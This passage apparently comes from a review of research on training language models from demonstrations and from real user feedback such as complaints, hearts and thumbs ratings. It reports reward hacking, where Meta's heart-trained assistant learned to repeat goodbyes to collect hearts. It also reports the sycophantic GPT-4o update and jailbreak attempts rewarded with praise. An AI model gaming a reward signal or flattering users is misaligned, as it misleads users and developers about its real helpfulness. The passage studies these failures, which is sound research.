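| Comparison | Harmlessness task | Helpfulness task |
|---|---|---|
| Against the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers | Won 68%, lost 18% | Won 93%, lost 3% |
| Against answers chosen by a reward model fitted to comparisons | Won 42%, lost 23% | Won 32%, lost 38% |

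On these tasks, a reward learned from demonstrations did about as well as one learned from comparisons. GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers, which may have favoured answers resembling its own, although separate reward models also gave the method high scores. The trained models, GPT-2 for harmlessness and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for helpfulness, were small even for 2024.

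### Learning the reward and the policy in turn

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, keep the demonstrations in the reward model's training data but update the reward as the model improves. They start from a fine-tuned model and repeat three steps:

1. The model answers the prompts, and the researchers pair each answer with the demonstration for the same prompt.
2. They train a reward model to score the demonstration higher, using the Bradley–Terry formula as if a person had preferred it.
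3. They train the policy to earn a high reward without moving far from the fine-tuned model.

As in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), training raises the reward for whatever appears more in the demonstrations than in the model's own answers. The stated aim is to find the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. Fine-tuning also aims to make the demonstrations as probable as possible, so if the reward model is flexible enough, any advantage of IRL must come from how the networks learn and generalise. The same applies to differences between reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

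The first experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. A 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote 10,000 demonstrations for a 1-billion-parameter one. After fine-tuning, the small model's summaries beat the large model's in 24% of comparisons judged by a GPT-4 model. The IRL rounds raised this to 33%. The reward model also became better at predicting human comparisons it had not trained on. But the large model had been through RLHF on human comparisons, so the result shows that demonstrations can pass human preferences from one model to another. This is a weaker claim than the paper's subtitle, "Alignment Without Explicit Human Preferences".

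The second experiment started from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and used UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with ChatGPT. The main comparison was with SPIN, which also treats demonstrations as preferred to the model's own answers but trains the language model on these pairs without a separate reward model. MT-Bench scores answers to two-part questions out of 10. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, so random guessing would score 50%.

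| Model | MT-Bench | RewardBench, average | RewardBench, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 5.37 | 56% | 62% |
| SPIN, first round | 6.16 | 44% | 62% |
| SPIN, second round | 3.29 | 39% | 52% |
| IRL, first round | 6.33 | 68% | 50% |
| IRL, second round | 6.60 | 70% | 49% |

The IRL model also raised the average score on six standard tests from 60.0% to 62.8%. SPIN's collapse in the second round suggests that its training became unstable, so the first round is a fairer comparison of the policies. In that round, IRL led by only 0.17 points. The gap between the reward models is much larger, which fits the view that a separate reward model generalises better than a reward implied by a policy.

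After two rounds, the reward model was no better than chance at recognising the safer of two answers, although the model it started from was right 62% of the time. This may be because ordinary helpful dialogues contain few examples of good refusals. A policy trained on this reward alone would get no useful guidance on safety.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports the same ordering of IRL, SPIN and the starting model on RewardBench, also using UltraChat. Developers can also combine kinds of data. In *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) fit one reward to both demonstrations and comparisons, and report large improvements over existing methods on language and simulated-robot tasks.

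*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) argues for demonstrations on practical grounds, because comparisons are costly, often ambiguous, and may require showing private data to annotators. A hospital, for example, could train a model on its doctors' existing written advice without sending patients' records to outside raters.

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, make the inferred reward easier to inspect by restricting the classifier to a small set of features of the whole answer. They report improvements both with and without an earlier fine-tuning stage. With so few features, a designer could see whether the reward depends on something irrelevant, such as the word "timetable". But as with Abbeel and Ng's driving features, the reward can't include anything the designer left out.

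### What users type next

Demonstrations are answers that someone wrote for others to copy. Most of what people do with a chatbot has no such purpose. They rephrase a request, complain, edit a draft, click on a heart or leave. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT:

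| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27% |
| New request | 40% |
| Another attempt, with some feedback | 27% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 5% |
| Praise | 1% |

After the fifth turn, attempts with feedback made up 83% of messages. Complaints and corrections are therefore common, especially in long conversations, while praise is rare.

Jin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite its unsatisfactory answers based on what the user said next. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the rewrites. They also gave the model a short description of each user's tastes, drawn from that user's earlier conversations. OpenAI's o3 model judged, from each user's point of view, whether the trained model's answers were better than ChatGPT's original ones.

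The original Llama model won 32.5% of these comparisons, and the trained one won 52.0%. A version trained on rewrites made without seeing the users' feedback won 46.3%, so about 14 of the 20 points gained came from training on rewritten answers and about 6 from the feedback. On AlpacaEval, a standard test with no user history, feedback added half a point (35.2% against 34.7%). Ten human judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original Llama's in 72.6% of cases.

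Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the rewriting. Their method asks how the model would have answered if it had known what the user was about to say, and gives each token the score

ln(probability of the token given the follow-up / its probability without it)

Suppose the commuter asks for the time of the next bus, gets a paragraph, and replies "just the time, please". The assistant gave a 60% probability to starting its answer with "The". If it had seen the reply first, it would have given 5%. The score is ln(0.05 / 0.6), or about −2.5, so training makes the assistant less likely to start with "The". If the commuter had changed the subject instead, the two probabilities would have been similar and the score close to zero. Under idealised assumptions, the scores for a whole answer add up to the user's hidden reward for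 it minus a normalising term, so this is another way to learn from a reward without building a reward model.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected because they contained feedback. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on a set of hard technical prompts rose from 14.0% to 15.5%. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, its AlpacaEval score rose only to 50.7%, and its score on the technical prompts fell to 13.4%. The changes were small, but the method did little damage when the data were poor.

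When the researchers fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model to copy the chatbot's answers in the same logs, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Older and weaker models had written those answers, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Much of the behaviour recorded in a chat log is the model's, and the user's next message may be the only sign that it was bad.

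Kleine Buening and colleagues also report that a model beat its original version more than 85% of the time after learning from 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers. Language models played both the user and the judge, though, and real users may be less consistent and less clear about what they want.

### Is the feedback too noisy to use?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' complaints could make a model worse. They took 20,000 conversations and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to train two small models on. In one version GPT-4o-mini saw the user's complaint, and in others it answered the original request from scratch. The table shows the results with WildChat data. WildBench has longer and harder requests than MT-Bench and uses its own scale, on which scores can be negative.

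| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random conversations, answered afresh | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Conversations with complaints, answered afresh | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Conversations with complaints, answered using them | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

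The complaints helped both models on the short questions and hurt both on the harder ones, where Vicuna ended up below its starting score. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

Praise was no safer to learn from. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users often praised the model for complying when it should have refused. In one of the two datasets, many of these requests were attempts to get around the model's safety training. A system that treated praise as a reward would learn from these users to comply with such requests.

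In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply that feedback is useful and that automatic judges miss the benefit. They had a model introduce errors into good answers, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial condition, so that they knew what needed fixing. They then asked the same model and a smaller one to improve the answers, with and without feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one. In real conversations, it raised the larger model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the smaller model's from 26% to 53%.

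An AI judge nevertheless often preferred the answers written without feedback. In real conversations where, by the researchers' measure, only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose that answer in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The researchers also found that a model judged errors less accurately when it could not fix them without help. This would explain why users' feedback is valuable, since it covers the errors the model misses, and why a model-based test would undervalue it.

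The evidence from real conversations is weaker than the evidence from planted errors. When the researchers checked the measure of success by hand, agreement beyond chance was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The experiments also tested only whether feedback helps to repair one answer, not whether training on it improves answers to other questions, which is where Liu and colleagues found harm. GPT-4 did the scoring in that study, so some bias is possible, but the questions were new and there was no earlier complaint for it to overlook. Both findings could be right, because a complaint may be good evidence about one answer without being a good guide to the next user's request.

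### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

The clearest example of usage data distorting a model comes from Meta's AI assistant, whose users can attach a heart to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would receive hearts, and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each on at least a million prompts from real users.

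| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users gave hearts to about one reply in a thousand, so the 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The 16% fall in helpfulness was much more widespread. The paper's introduction says the gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with that fall.

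People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. Trained on hearts, the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and to users who had shown no sign of leaving. Goodbyes stopped being a sign of a satisfied user once the model used them to get hearts. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

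### Why usage data misleads

The system shapes the behaviour it learns from. Users can react only to the answers they get, and a model that ends conversations early prevents some complaints. Han and colleagues mention other signals a company could use, such as whether the user carries on talking or returns the next day, but both are ambiguous. A commuter may stop replying because the answer was right or because they have given up, and may return every morning because the assistant is useful or because they have to ask for the platform number it always leaves out.

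Signals of this kind also favour replies that are pleasant or keep people coming back. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to stay. The odds of staying were 8% higher for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies with a heart. The trained model became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it penalised justified refusals.

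Flattery is a related risk. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model too agreeable. The company later wrote that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

People who leave evidence of their preferences may also differ from those who don't. Jin and colleagues estimated the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations and found that 84.5% favoured serious, formal answers and 4.9% casual, humorous ones. Heart reactions pushed Meta's model in the opposite direction. The two products attract different users, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a signal attached to one reply in a thousand could easily reflect a small group's taste.

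Heavy users are another source of imbalance. Jin and colleagues got better results from training on the more varied data of 1,268 users than from training on the same amount of data from ten heavy users.

### Corrections, and what they achieved

Filtering has had the largest measured effect. When Jin and colleagues used reward models to discard poor prompts and rewrites, training raised their user-based score by 23.4 points, compared with 2.5 without the filter. But most reward models learn their standards from comparisons, and when they do, everyday behaviour supplements deliberate judgements rather than replacing them.

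A second kind of filter removes feedback that applies to only one person. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model shouldn't learn to give everyone vegan recipes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter real feedback this way, and it classified only 48% as relevant to all users. A human checker agreed with 86% of its decisions. The other feedback could still be useful for personalisation, where the aim is to learn one user's tastes.

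Filtering worked less well for hearts. Han and colleagues tried removing examples in which users had rewarded unsafe replies, but this barely reduced the reward model's bias against refusals, so they relied on the separate safety reward. Lowering the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 stopped the repeated goodbyes and cut the loss of helpfulness to 4%, but also eliminated about two-thirds of the gain in hearts. They suggest counting hearts only when a reply already scores well for helpfulness, so that a goodbye would earn a reward only where a helpful assistant might say one, but they did not test this.

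Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the prompt the model uses to interpret a follow-up, but they have not shown that this works.

WildChat's users shared their conversations in exchange for free access to the chatbot, but someone who complains to an ordinary commercial assistant may not know that the complaint could become training data. Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained on dialogues may leak private details from them, and ask others to use their method only for research. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and rules on how companies collect such data. Asking for consent would also change the data, since the users who agree may differ from those who refuse. People who know that a model learns from their complaints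 may also complain more strategically or, as Jin and colleagues expect, more often.
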